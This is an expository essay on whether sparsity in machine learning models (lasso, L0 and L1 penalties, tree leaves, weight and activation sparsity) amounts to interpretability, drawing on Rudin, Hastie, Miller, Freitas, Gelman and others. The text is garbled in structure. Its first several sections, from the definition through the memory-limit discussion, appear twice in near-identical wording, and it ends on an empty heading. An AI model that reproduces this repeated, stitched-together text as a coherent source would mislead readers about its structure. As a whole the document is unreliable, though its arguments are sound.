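# Sparsity and the definition of interpretability in machine learning

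## What sparsity is and why it is linked to interpretability

In statistics and machine learning, sparsity is the property of having few non-zero or active parts. A predictive model is a formula or procedure, fitted to past data, that predicts something about a case from known facts, such as a patient's risk of disease from their age and weight. A sparse model might use only a few of the available facts, contain only a few rules, or have most of its internal numbers at exactly zero. Interpretability is, roughly, how well people can understand how a model makes its predictions. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020) note in their review, *Interpretability and Explainability*, that the field has no agreed definition of it. Many researchers still treat sparsity and interpretability as closely related, or even as the same thing, because they think people can more easily understand a model with fewer parts.

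### A model of crime in 50 cities

In *Statistical Learning with Sparsity*, Hastie, Tibshirani and Wainwright (2015) fit a linear model with five input variables to the reported crime rate per million residents in 50 US cities. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds the results and a constant.

| Input | All five inputs | Lasso | Refit on three inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
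| Police funding, dollars per resident | 10.98 | 8.84 | 11.29 |
| % of people 25 and over with four years of high school | −6.09 | −1.41 | −4.76 |
| % of 16- to 19-year-olds neither in high school nor graduates | 5.48 | 3.12 | 3.44 |
| % of 18- to 24-year-olds in college | 0.38 | 0 | – |
| % of people 25 and over with four years of college | 5.50 | 0 | – |

The first column comes from least squares, the standard method, which picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors. Among cities with the same values for the other four inputs, one more dollar of police funding per resident goes with about 11 more reported crimes per million. The second column comes from the lasso, a method (explained below) that can set coefficients to exactly zero. Here it drops both college variables. The last column comes from applying least squares again to the three remaining inputs.

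Someone who wants a prediction now has to look up three figures instead of five. But the remaining coefficients have also changed. The high-school coefficient goes from −6.09 to −4.76, and its meaning changes too, because it now describes the difference between cities that match on two other inputs instead of four. The number of inputs kept also depends on the analyst. Hastie and colleagues estimated the error of models of various sizes by repeatedly fitting on part of the data and testing on the rest, and three inputs gave the lowest error. A common rule of thumb, which takes the most constrained model whose error is within one standard error of the best, leaves only one input.

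Even with the college variables removed, a reader of the three-input model can make a serious mistake by concluding from its largest coefficient that police spending causes crime. Hastie and colleagues think it more likely that cities put police resources where crime was already high.

### What can be sparse

The crime model and a tumour classifier in the same book are both sparse in their inputs. The classifier sorts tumour samples into 15 types using gene activity. The lasso kept 254 of the 4,718 available genes and misclassified about 10% of samples, compared with 13% for a standard method that used all of them. A model that is sparse relative to the available inputs is not necessarily small, since 254 genes are still far more than anyone can keep in mind.

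The sparsity of a decision tree is usually measured by its number of leaves. A tree is a branching series of questions about a case, and each path ends in a leaf, which holds a prediction. A tree that splits repeatedly on the same two variables has few inputs but many leaves. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe the goal of a tree-building method as minimizing the average error plus a constant times the number of leaves. If the constant is 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it cuts the error rate by more than one percentage point. Similar methods exist for lists and sets of if-then rules.

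Neural networks pass their inputs through layers of weighted sums, and sparsity may refer to the weights in those sums. Weight sparsity means that most of the weights are exactly zero. A network that uses few inputs may still have mostly nonzero weights in its later layers. For example, Marcinkevičs and Vogt describe a "sparse-input" network, due to Feng and Simon, whose training penalty can remove every connection leading out of a given input. The later layers get a milder penalty that shrinks weights without setting them to zero.

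Activation sparsity means that each input uses only a small part of a large dictionary of patterns. Image compression is an old example. Nearly all the pixels of a photograph are non-zero, but one can also write the photograph as a sum of wavelets, which are small standard patterns of different sizes and positions. Hastie and colleagues reproduce a case in which a million-pixel image looks almost unchanged after its 25,000 largest wavelet coefficients are kept and the other 97.5% are set to zero. Another photograph would need a different 25,000, so the full dictionary stays large. Sparse autoencoders apply the same idea to the internal activity of language models.

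Finally, a single decision can be sparse even if the model is not. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measures this with a Sparse Explanation Value. For an applicant whom a model rates as high-risk, the value is the smallest number of features that must be changed to match a reference case, which represents typical low-risk applicants, before the rating flips. In the paper's illustration, the applicant rents, wants more than $10,000 and stopped at high school, while the reference applicant has a mortgage, wants $5,000 to $10,000 and holds a bachelor's degree. Changing one feature is not enough, but changing both the housing and the loan amount flips the rating, so the value is 2. For someone refused a loan purely for lack of a credit history, the value is 1, however many other features the model contains. Sun and colleagues found that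 many common types of model already have low values without special training.

### Counting parts and penalising them

For linear models two formulas do most of the work. The L0 count of a list of coefficients is the number of them that are not zero. The L1 norm is the sum of their sizes, ignoring signs. For the coefficients 4, −0.9 and 0.3:

L0 = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3
L1 = 4 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 5.2

Halving all three coefficients halves L1 to 2.6 but leaves L0 at 3. Ryan Tibshirani points out in *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression* that L0 is therefore not strictly a norm.

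To get a sparse model, an analyst adds one of these quantities, times a chosen constant λ, to the prediction error, and then minimises the total. Suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated and suitably scaled, so that each coefficient can be treated on its own and setting a coefficient b to zero adds b²/2 to the error. Let λ be 0.5. Under the L0 penalty, dropping −0.9 adds 0.405 to the error and saves 0.5, so it goes. Dropping 4 would add 8, so it stays. The L1 penalty instead moves every coefficient 0.5 towards zero and stops there:

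L0 penalty: (4, −0.9, 0.3) becomes (4, 0, 0)
L1 penalty: (4, −0.9, 0.3) becomes (3.5, −0.4, 0)

An older method, ridge regression, penalises the sum of the squared coefficients. With the same λ it would halve all three and zero none.

The goal is to limit the number of nonzero coefficients, which L0 counts, but L1 is used instead because it is easier to compute with. The L0 problem is in effect a search among all subsets of the inputs, and fifty candidate inputs have more than a thousand trillion subsets. The L1 problem is convex, so a method that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck in a false minimum. Penalties that add up the coefficients' sizes raised to some power produce zeros only if the power is at most 1 and are convex only if it is at least 1, so the lasso, which uses a power of exactly 1, is the only one with both properties.

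The lasso needs a large λ to make a model very sparse, but a large λ also shrinks the coefficients that remain. Rudin and colleagues warn that solutions get worse as they become sparser. The shrinkage is mild in the crime data, where the funding coefficient is 8.84 under the lasso and 11.29 after refitting.

*Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) introduced the lasso and stated in its abstract that the method tends to produce coefficients of exactly zero "and hence gives interpretable models". This reasoning substitutes the L1 norm for L0, the number of nonzero coefficients, and then substitutes L0 for understanding. A large body of statistical theory covers the first substitution, but the paper does not test the second with readers.

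### Why few parts might help people

One good reason to fit a sparse model is statistical and doesn't depend on whether people can understand the model. When a dataset has more inputs than observations, infinitely many linear models fit it perfectly, and nearly all of them will predict badly on new cases. If only a few inputs matter, the lasso can still estimate their effects reasonably well, even when we don't know in advance which inputs those are. If most of the inputs matter, no method does well, so we might as well use one suited to the sparse case. Hastie and colleagues call this the "bet on sparsity".

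The best-known argument about people is based on the limits of memory. Rudin and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both write that humans can handle only 7±2 "cognitive entities" at once. The figure comes from Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), which reviewed several kinds of experiment. People can sort tones or line lengths into about seven categories without error, and they can repeat back a list of about seven items. Miller argued that these were different limits and called it a fundamental mistake to treat them as one. He held that immediate memory is limited by the number of chunks, which are units already familiar to the person. A reader who recognises FBI, CIA and USA can remember the letters FBICIAUSA as three chunks instead of nine. Sidney Smith, one of Miller's sources, practised recoding binary digits into larger units and could then repeat back about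 40 digits in a row.

Later estimates are lower. Nelson Cowan's review, *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), puts the limit at three to five chunks when people cannot rehearse or regroup the material. *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect* (Cowan, 2015) quotes an email in which Miller recalled the economist Herbert Simon saying, "George had the right idea, but the wrong number." Researchers still disagree about how to define and measure the limit.

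The memory argument supports the claim that people will struggle to hold many unfamiliar and interacting parts in mind together, but it does not directly set a maximum size for an interpretable model. Memory-span experiments test what people can repeat after one hearing, whereas someone studying a model usually has it on paper or a screen. A person adding up a column of points needs to remember only the running total, whether the column has five rows or fifteen. And if memory is measured in chunks, counting variables overstates the load on an expert who sees several of them as one familiar pattern.

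The other arguments are more down to earth, and I find that each favours a different kind of sparsity.

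## What sparsity is and why it is linked to interpretability

In statistics and machine learning, sparsity is the property of having few non-zero or active parts. A predictive model is a formula or procedure, fitted to past data, that uses known facts about a case to make a prediction. For example, it might use a patient's age and weight to predict their risk of disease. A sparse model might use only a few of the available facts, contain only a few rules, or have most of its internal numbers at exactly zero. Interpretability is, roughly, the degree to which people can understand how a model arrives at its predictions, but the field has no agreed definition, as Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020) note in their review, *Interpretability and Explainability*. Many researchers nonetheless treat sparsity and interpretability as closely related or even the same, reasoning that a model with fewer parts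 leaves less to understand.

### A model of crime in 50 cities

In *Statistical Learning with Sparsity*, Hastie, Tibshirani and Wainwright (2015) fit a linear model with five inputs to the reported crime rate, per million residents, of 50 US cities. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed number, called its coefficient, and adds the results to a constant.

| Input | All five inputs | Lasso | Refit on three inputs |
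|---|---|---|---|
| Police funding, dollars per resident | 10.98 | 8.84 | 11.29 |
| % of people 25 and over with four years of high school | −6.09 | −1.41 | −4.76 |
| % of 16- to 19-year-olds neither in high school nor graduates | 5.48 | 3.12 | 3.44 |
| % of 18- to 24-year-olds in college | 0.38 | 0 | – |
| % of people 25 and over with at least four years of college | 5.50 | 0 | – |

The first column of numbers comes from least squares, the standard method, which picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors. Among cities alike in the other four respects, one more dollar of police funding per resident is associated with about 11 more reported crimes per million. The second column comes from the lasso (explained below), which can set coefficients to exactly zero and here drops both college variables. The last column comes from applying least squares again to the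 three remaining inputs.

A prediction now requires looking up three figures instead of five, but the remaining coefficients have also changed. The high-school coefficient goes from −6.09 to −4.76, because it now compares cities that match on two other inputs instead of four. The number of inputs kept also depends on how the analyst chooses the model. Hastie and colleagues estimated the error of models of various sizes by repeatedly fitting on part of the data and testing on the rest, and three inputs gave the lowest error. A common rule of thumb, which takes the most constrained model whose error is within one standard error of the lowest, keeps only one input.

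Even with the college variables removed, a reader of the three-input model can wrongly infer from its largest coefficient that police spending produces crime. Hastie and colleagues think it more likely that cities have focused police resources where crime was already high.

### What can be sparse

Like the crime model, a classifier in the same book is sparse in its inputs. It sorts cancer samples into 15 classes by gene activity, and the lasso kept 254 of the 4,718 genes available. It misclassified about 10% of samples, against 13% for a standard method that used all the genes. But a model that is sparse relative to the available inputs can still be large, and 254 genes are far more than anyone can keep in mind.

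The sparsity of a decision tree is usually measured by its number of leaves. A tree is a series of questions about a case, and each path through the questions ends in a leaf, which holds a prediction. A tree that splits repeatedly on the same two variables has few inputs but many leaves. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) define the goal of a tree-building method as minimizing the average error plus a constant times the number of leaves. If the constant is 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it cuts the error rate by more than one percentage point. Similar methods exist for lists and sets of if-then rules.

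Neural networks pass their inputs through layers of weighted sums, and their sparsity may be measured by counting weights. Weight sparsity means that most of the weights are exactly zero. A network can use few inputs without having sparse weights. For example, Marcinkevičs and Vogt describe Feng and Simon's "sparse-input" network, whose training penalty can remove every connection from a given input. The penalty on later layers shrinks weights without making them zero, so those layers may remain dense.

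Activation sparsity means that only a few components are active on any single input. Image compression provides an example. Nearly all the pixels of a photograph are non-zero, but one can also write the photograph as a sum of wavelets, which are small standard patterns of different sizes and positions. Hastie and colleagues reproduce a case in which a megapixel image looks almost the same when rebuilt from its 25,000 largest wavelet coefficients, about 2.5% of the total. Another photograph would need a different 25,000, so the full dictionary of patterns stays large even though each image uses a small part of it. Sparse autoencoders apply the same idea to the internal activity of language models.

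Finally, a single decision can be sparse even if the model is not. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, measure this with a Sparse Explanation Value. For an applicant whom a model rates as high-risk, this is the smallest number of features that must be replaced with those of a typical low-risk applicant to flip the rating. In their illustration, the applicant rents, wants to borrow more than $10,000 and stopped at high school, while the reference applicant has a mortgage, wants $5,000 to $10,000 and holds a bachelor's degree. No single replacement flips the rating, but replacing both the housing and the loan amount does, so the value is 2. If a bank refuses someone purely for lack of a credit history, the value is 1, however many other features the model contains. Sun and colleagues found that most common types of model already have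 low values without special training.

### Counting parts and penalising them

For linear models two formulas do most of the work. The L0 count of a list of coefficients is the number of them that are not zero. The L1 norm is the sum of their sizes, ignoring signs. For the coefficients 4, −0.9 and 0.3:

- L0 = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3
- L1 = 4 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 5.2

Halving all three coefficients halves L1, to 2.6, but leaves L0 at 3. L0 is therefore not strictly a norm, as Ryan Tibshirani points out in *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression*.

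To get a sparse model, an analyst adds one of these quantities, times a chosen constant λ, to the prediction error, and then minimises the total. Suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated and suitably scaled, so that the analyst can treat each coefficient on its own, and setting a coefficient b to zero adds b²/2 to the error. Let λ be 0.5. Under the L0 penalty, dropping −0.9 adds 0.405 to the error and saves 0.5, so it goes. Dropping 4 would add 8, so it stays. The L1 penalty instead moves every coefficient 0.5 towards zero and stops there:

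- L0 penalty: (4, −0.9, 0.3) becomes (4, 0, 0)
- L1 penalty: (4, −0.9, 0.3) becomes (3.5, −0.4, 0)

An older method, ridge regression, penalises the sum of the squared coefficients. With the same λ it would halve all three and zero none.

The lasso uses L1 as a substitute for L0 because L0 is hard to minimize. The L0 problem is in effect a search among subsets of the inputs, and fifty candidate inputs have more than a thousand trillion subsets. The L1 problem is convex, so a method that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. A penalty that adds up the coefficients' sizes raised to some power produces zeros only if the power is at most 1 and is convex only if it is at least 1, so the lasso's power of 1 is the only one that gives both.

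Making a lasso model very sparse requires a large λ, which also shrinks the remaining coefficients. Rudin and colleagues warn that the solutions get worse as they get sparser. The shrinkage is mild in the crime data, where the funding coefficient is 8.84 under the lasso and 11.29 after refitting.

*Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) introduced the lasso and stated in its abstract that the method tends to produce coefficients of exactly zero "and hence gives interpretable models". This inference uses the L1 norm (the sum of the coefficients' absolute values) as a substitute for L0 (the number of nonzero coefficients), and then L0 as a substitute for understanding. A large body of statistical theory covers the first substitution, but the 1996 paper does not test the second with readers.

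### Why few parts might help people

One good reason to fit a sparse model is statistical, and doesn't depend on whether people can understand the model. When a dataset has more inputs than observations, infinitely many linear models fit it perfectly, and they almost surely fit its noise too. If only a few inputs matter, the lasso can still estimate their effects reasonably well without knowing in advance which ones they are. If most of them matter, no method does well, so we may as well use one suited to the sparse case. Hastie and colleagues call this the "bet on sparsity".

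The best-known argument about people is that their memory is limited. Rudin and colleagues write that humans can handle only 7±2 "cognitive entities" at once. The figure comes from Miller (1956), *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, which reviewed several kinds of experiment. People can sort tones or line lengths into about seven categories without error, and they can repeat back a list of about seven items. Miller argued that these limits are different and that treating them as one is a fundamental mistake. In his account, immediate memory can hold only a limited number of chunks, which are units already familiar to the person. A reader who recognizes FBI, CIA and USA can remember the letters FBICIAUSA as three chunks instead of nine. Miller describes an experiment in which the psychologist Sidney Smith trained himself to recode binary digits into larger units and could then recall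 about 40 digits in a row.

Later estimates are lower. Nelson Cowan's review, *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), puts the limit at three to five chunks when people cannot rehearse or regroup the material. The economist Herbert Simon said that "George had the right idea, but the wrong number," as Miller recalled in an email quoted in Cowan's *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect* (2015).

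The memory argument supports the claim that people will struggle to hold many unfamiliar parts in mind at once, but it doesn't directly set a maximum size for an interpretable model. Memory-span experiments test what people can repeat after one presentation, whereas someone studying a model usually has it on paper or a screen. A person adding up a column of points needs to remember only the running total, however long the column is. And if memory capacity is measured in chunks, counting variables overstates the load on an expert who sees several of them as one familiar pattern.

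Rudin and colleagues add practical arguments that favour different kinds of sparsity. One is that models with fewer inputs leave less room for typing errors. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, could require over 130 variables, and mistyped entries have affected its outcomes. If a clerk gets one entry in a hundred wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain an error, against about 5% of forms with five. Only the number of inputs affects this risk, so it is the same for a five-input tree with 200 leaves as for one with far fewer. But a doctor who has to memorise the model needs all of it to be small, including the number of leaves.

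A simple scoring model can also make "what if" questions easy to answer. Rudin and colleagues show a screening score for sleep apnea that gives 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, 2 more for at least 40, and −6 for being female. A total above 1 is a positive screen. A 65-year-old woman with an index of 32 scores 0. If she develops hypertension, she scores 4 and screens positive. Anyone can do this in their head, but Rudin and colleagues observe that it would be much harder if the points were 53.2, 41.1, 16.3, 23.6 and −61.8. Both versions have five non-zero terms, so the ease must come at least partly from the small whole numbers.

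### Five claims about sparsity

People who link sparsity to interpretability may have any of these claims in mind:

- Identity: interpretability simply means sparsity.
- Sufficiency: if a model is sparse, it is interpretable.
- Necessity: if a model is not sparse, it is not interpretable.
- Component: sparsity is one of several properties that contribute to interpretability.
- Proxy: sparsity is easy to count and tracks interpretability well enough to stand in for it.

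Identity is the strongest claim, since it implies both sufficiency and necessity. It is a claim about meaning, so one clear counterexample refutes it. The two apnea scores seem to be a counterexample, because they have the same number of terms but people can reason with one more easily than with the other.

A sparse model or explanation that people cannot follow, or that misleads them, is evidence that sparsity is not sufficient for interpretability. *Improving Decision Sparsity* (Sun, Wang and Rudin, 2024) describes a 21-year-old loan applicant who is told that the decision would change if their 3-year credit history were 15 years long. The explanation uses one feature and is true of the model, but the applicant would have had to start borrowing at the age of six. Sparse models can also be unstable, and *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) advises against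 interpreting their coefficients if small changes to the data change which variables the model keeps. A defender of sufficiency could reply that the reader still understands the model and is only wrong about the world. That is a fair reply to the police-funding mistake, but it gives up much of what people want interpretability for.

Sparsity is not necessary for interpretability if people can understand a model that is not sparse. A large model whose individual decisions each depend on one or two features is a counterexample to the claim that the whole model must be sparse, but not to the claim that each decision must be. The type of data also matters. Rudin and colleagues ask whether anyone would call an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels.

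None of this contradicts the claim that sparsity is one component of interpretability, which Rudin and colleagues endorse. Marcinkevičs and Vogt likewise list sparsity alongside monotonicity (raising an input never moves the prediction in the unexpected direction), additivity and causality. To refute this claim, one would have to vary a model's size while holding its other properties fixed, and find that people understood the smaller versions no better.

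The proxy claim is a matter of degree, and it could be true even if the first three claims are false. It predicts that, among the models being compared, people will tend to understand those with fewer parts better. A weak or reversed correlation would count against it. The correlation might also hold among trees, when the parts counted are leaves, but fail between a tree and a linear model, because there is no obvious way to decide how many coefficients a leaf is equivalent to.

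## What model builders and their critics have written

Few writers on machine learning say which of these five claims they hold. A reader has to infer it from how they define interpretability and what they count when they report results, and the two often don't match.

Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that people have traditionally associated interpretability with sparsity, but write that model creators "generally would not *equate*" the two. In their view, sparsity is often one component of interpretability, and the typical interpretable model is sparse enough and has other desirable properties too. They cite no survey for their claim about what model creators think, so that claim is worth comparing with what model creators have published.

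### A definition that depends on the domain

Rudin and colleagues define an interpretable model as one that satisfies a set of domain-specific constraints that help people understand the model, its predictions or the data. They compare choosing these constraints to choosing a performance measure, which will differ between ranking search results and screening for cancer. Just as nobody expects one performance measure to be best for both tasks, they doubt that there is one best measure of interpretability.

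They put the definition into a general formula:

minimize, over all f in F: (1/n) Σ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C × InterpretabilityPenalty(f)
subject to: InterpretabilityConstraint(f)

- f is a candidate model, and F is the family of models that the analyst is willing to consider, such as all decision trees.
- zᵢ is one of the n cases in the data, usually a set of features together with the true outcome.
- Loss(f, zᵢ) measures how badly f does on that case. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, its average is the error rate.
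- InterpretabilityPenalty(f) is a number that goes up as the model gets harder to understand. C sets how much accuracy the analyst will give up to lower it.
- InterpretabilityConstraint(f) is a condition that f must meet whatever the cost in accuracy.

The tree-building objective described earlier is a special case in which the penalty is the number of leaves, multiplied by a constant C and added to the average error. Suppose that C is 0.01 and that two trees predict the risk of a heart attack. One has 5 leaves and an error rate of 20%, for a total of 0.25. The other has 8 leaves and an error rate of 18%, for a total of 0.26, so the smaller tree is better by this measure. Now suppose the hospital also requires monotonicity, meaning that the predicted risk must never fall as the number of past strokes rises. If only the larger tree meets this requirement, it is the better choice despite its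 higher total.

The general formula does not include sparsity, but an analyst who uses the formula must replace its penalty with something computable, and the number of parts in the model is the easiest choice. Rudin and colleagues warn that a model found this way may still not be interpretable enough to use. They suggest building many models that satisfy the known constraints, letting domain experts choose among them, and using the experts' reasons to refine the definition of interpretability.

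They list many other possible constraints. A model might break down into sub-models, such as separate small models for an applicant's length of credit and history of default. It might justify a prediction by pointing to similar past cases, or keep different concepts in different parts of a neural network. It might have to obey the laws of physics, or favour some variables over others. *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (2021) gives a partly different list of six constraints (sparsity, additivity, linearity, smoothness, monotonicity and near-orthogonality) and rates models on each with one to four stars. In *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Leblanc (2023) distinguishes "sparse" models, which have few non-zero parameters, from "parsimonious" models, which have few features. Both properties make it easier to see what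 each part of a model does, but Leblanc adds that interpretability is "even more complicated than that".

### Tables and photographs

Rudin and colleagues write that sparsity is usually part of the definition of interpretability for tabular data but generally not for natural images. In a table of patient records, each column, such as age or number of past strokes, means something on its own and means the same thing in every row. A doctor who sees that a model uses only three columns knows what they are and can ask whether the model uses them sensibly. A pixel has no fixed meaning, since the one in row 40, column 112 may fall on a dog's ear in one photograph and on the sky in the next. Someone reading a classifier that used only five pixels would still have no idea what it was detecting.

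For images, Rudin and colleagues prefer networks that compare part of a new picture with part of a training picture, so that a person can look at both. They use the analogy of an estate agent pricing a house. An agent who says only that the price comes from the roof and the backyard hasn't explained how they affect it. A more helpful agent compares them with the roofs and backyards of similar houses. The analogy is aimed at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels a network relies on, but it also applies to sparsity, because the first agent's explanation is unhelpful even though it has only two parts.

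Even with tabular data, the case for sparsity may depend on how many signals drive the outcome. Murdoch and colleagues recommend it when the practitioner believes there are only a few. Genomic datasets can have millions of features, and sparsity penalties have let researchers summarize the key interactions in heatmaps with few enough variables for a person to analyse. If thousands of genes each had a small effect, a short list would be just as easy to read but would misdescribe the biology.

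### What builders count

In the position paper *Comprehensible Classification Models*, Freitas (2014) found that nearly all work on the trade-off between accuracy and comprehensibility measured comprehensibility by model size.

Recent papers on symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a dataset, do much the same. *GENSR* (2026) measures interpretability by the number of tokens in the final equation. *Complex Equation Learner* (2026) reports the number of nodes in the expression "to assess interpretability". A node is a variable, a constant or an operation, so x + y + z has five nodes, and so does sin(log(x × y)). Most people would find the sum much easier to reason about. Aldeia's doctoral thesis, *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025), describes the field's appeal as combining accuracy with interpretable models, and then reports the accuracy and simplicity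 of different methods. In work on neural networks, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) also uses the size of circuits as its main measure of interpretability.

Some model builders openly use sparsity as a proxy for interpretability. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. They call interpretability multifaceted and note that many aspects of it depend on subjective human judgment, so to compare methods consistently on that scale, they use "structural proxies" such as the sparsity of linear models and the size of trees. But the distinction between proxy and interpretability is hard to maintain. In their abstract, they use the term "interpretability tax" for the finding that methods which explicitly optimize for structural sparsity take significantly longer to train, although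 this finding concerns only sparsity.

As early as 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman wrote that "accuracy and simplicity (interpretability) are in conflict", putting "interpretability" in brackets as if it meant the same thing as simplicity. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, quotes this sentence and objects that Breiman's idea of simplicity was too narrow, because it probably covered only linear models and trees built by an early method. Rudin counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a piece of paper. This includes generalized additive models, which give each input its own curve and add up the results. In a linear model of reoffending, each extra year of age must change the score by the same amount. An additive model can more realistically let the risk fall with age and then level off, although its curve takes more numbers to write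 down than a straight line. So a model can be simple in Rudin's sense without having the fewest parameters. Yet the same essay refers to "simpler, more interpretable" functions without distinguishing between the two words.

Counting parts also makes it hard to compare models of different types. Bibal and Frénay (2016), in *Introduction to Interpretability in Machine Learning*, point out that one cannot compare the number of nodes in a decision tree with the number in a neural network. To address this, *Symbolic Quantile Regression for the Interpretable Prediction of Conditional Quantiles* (2025) adopts a measure from Jo and colleagues called decision complexity, which is the minimum number of parameters a classifier needs to make a prediction for a new case. This measure still counts parts, but it puts different types of model on the same scale.

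### Sixteen works on scientific equations

The most systematic evidence that builders equate the two words comes from equation discovery, a field whose researchers use data to find the equations that govern physical systems. In its best-known method, SINDy, the user supplies a library of candidate terms and the algorithm keeps only a few of them. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, tabulated the notions of interpretability in 16 works on equation discovery and symbolic regression. By sparsity they mean a compact expression made of familiar functions. By transparency they mean that an analyst can look at the expression and easily infer how it behaves over a wide range of inputs. Mechanism means understanding what the expression stands for physically. Their entries add up as follows:

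| Notions of interpretability | Number of works |
|---|---|
| Sparsity alone | 7 |
| Sparsity and transparency | 7 |
| Sparsity and mechanism | 1 |
| All three | 1 |

Rowan and Doostan conclude that the vast majority of these papers equate interpretability with sparsity. I think their table supports a weaker conclusion. Sparsity appears in all 16 works, but nine combine it with something else, such as transparency, and so do not treat interpretability as sparsity alone.

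Some of the seven remaining entries are uncertain, because Rowan and Doostan inferred many of the definitions from context. They say that the original SINDy paper doesn't explicitly discuss interpretability. They classified it by its comparison of SINDy with Kepler's discovery of the laws of planetary motion, and they classified a paper by Udrescu and Tegmark similarly. Without those two, five works use sparsity alone. Other entries could also have been classified differently. For example, Rowan and Doostan's text describes the notion of interpretability in a paper by Flaschel and colleagues as a mix of transparency, sparsity and mechanism, but their table leaves out mechanism.

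The choice of works also meant that sparsity was to be expected in nearly every paper. Rowan and Doostan focus on methods that claim to be interpretable because they find sparse equations, and set aside those that represent the dynamics with a deep neural network and make no such claim. The table is good evidence that researchers in this field rely on sparsity when they call a model interpretable, and that they seldom define "interpretable". It doesn't show how many of them would refuse to call a short equation interpretable if nobody knew what its terms meant.

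One of the seven explicitly links sparsity to interpretability. Champion and colleagues, who extended SINDy to cases where the right variables are unknown, describe models as "sparse and hence interpretable". Tibshirani used almost the same words about the lasso in 1996. Read strictly, "hence" means that sparsity is enough to make a model interpretable, not that the two are the same, since a model could be interpretable for some other reason.

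### Objections to measuring size

Critics have long complained about defining interpretability as sparsity. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, quote Michael Pazzani's remark from 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible, or that size is the only factor. Researchers have since run such studies. Freitas's objections are mostly about aspects of comprehensibility that model size doesn't capture.

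Freitas's basic objection is that size is a syntactic measure, which depends on how many symbols a model contains and not on what they mean. If someone takes a five-leaf tree that splits on age, blood pressure and smoking and relabels those variables X1, X2 and X3, the tree still has five leaves, but a doctor can no longer make sense of it. This is a strong objection to the identity and sufficiency claims. It is a weaker objection to the proxy claim, because in practice people usually compare models built from the same variables with the same labels.

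Freitas also argues that users may reject a model for being too simple, and borrows Elomaa's example of a decision tree with a single node, "Fever". A doctor would be unlikely to accept such a small tree for diagnosing patients. Rudin and colleagues cite both on this point and agree that a sparser model is not always more interpretable. But they also hold that sparsity is necessary in many real applications, particularly where a practitioner has to memorize the model.

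How much the Fever tree proves depends on the definition of interpretability. The doctor who rejects the tree understands it, so Bibal and Frénay treat this kind of case as a failure of usability and reserve "interpretability" for the ability to understand a model. They also distinguish justifiability, or agreement with what is already known in the field. Fürnkranz and colleagues include all three in interpretability, as its syntactic, epistemic and pragmatic aspects. Their example is a model in which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. Anyone can apply it, but it conflicts with what we know about weather. Another model predicts that tomorrow will be about as warm as today. It is easy to apply and fits our experience, yet few people would accept it as an explanation of a forecast. Both models are tiny, so they refute the claim that sparsity is enough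 to make a model interpretable, but only if interpretability has Fürnkranz and colleagues' broad meaning rather than Bibal and Frénay's narrow one.

Freitas's last objection is that people disagree about how large is too large. He cites one study in which 41 rules overwhelmed a user and another in which a user worked through 29,050. If so, no fixed number of rules can separate interpretable models from uninterpretable ones. But the two users may not have been doing the same task. Fürnkranz and colleagues note that a set of rules is modular, and that people can often grasp the individual rules more easily than the complete theory. A patient expert can check thousands of rules one at a time without understanding how they work together. In that case, the number of rules determines how long the job takes, and the length of each rule may matter more for whether the expert understands it. A defender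 of size as a proxy for interpretability could accept all this and still predict that each user, on a given task, would do better with fewer parts.

### Gelman's question

In 2022 the statistician Andrew Gelman read the abstract of a talk by Rudin, which contained the sentence "Simpler, interpretable models would be better." Gelman asked whether it would make sense to separate "simpler" from "interpretable". Gelman suggested that in social and environmental science, a more complicated model can be more interpretable because it adjusts for more factors. For example, Gelman finds a political polling model easier to interpret and explain if it adjusts for respondents' education, and being able to write the model on an index card would be no real advantage.

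Suppose, for example, that graduates make up 60% of the people who answered a poll but only 40% of voters, and that 60% of graduates and 45% of everyone else support a candidate. The plain average of the answers is 54%, while weighting the two groups by their share of voters gives 51%. The plain average takes less arithmetic, but anyone who wants to know what it implies about the election still has to account for the respondents' education, which the adjusted model already does.

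Rudin agreed, replying, "My definition of interpretability is totally domain dependent." Rudin explained that the talk was about sparse models because they are useful for medical, criminal justice and energy reliability problems. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) had already said that there can never be a single definition of interpretability, and that sparsity is useful in some domains and not in others.

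Gelman and Rudin may agree less than they seem to. Gelman was asking which model makes it easier to draw conclusions about the public from a number. Rudin's work on tables is mostly about whether a person can follow how a model gets from its inputs to its prediction. The adjusted figure is easier to draw conclusions from, even though the plain average is easier to follow. A definition that varies by domain can cover both answers, but only if "interpretable" refers to different kinds of understanding in different domains.

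### Where builders and critics disagree

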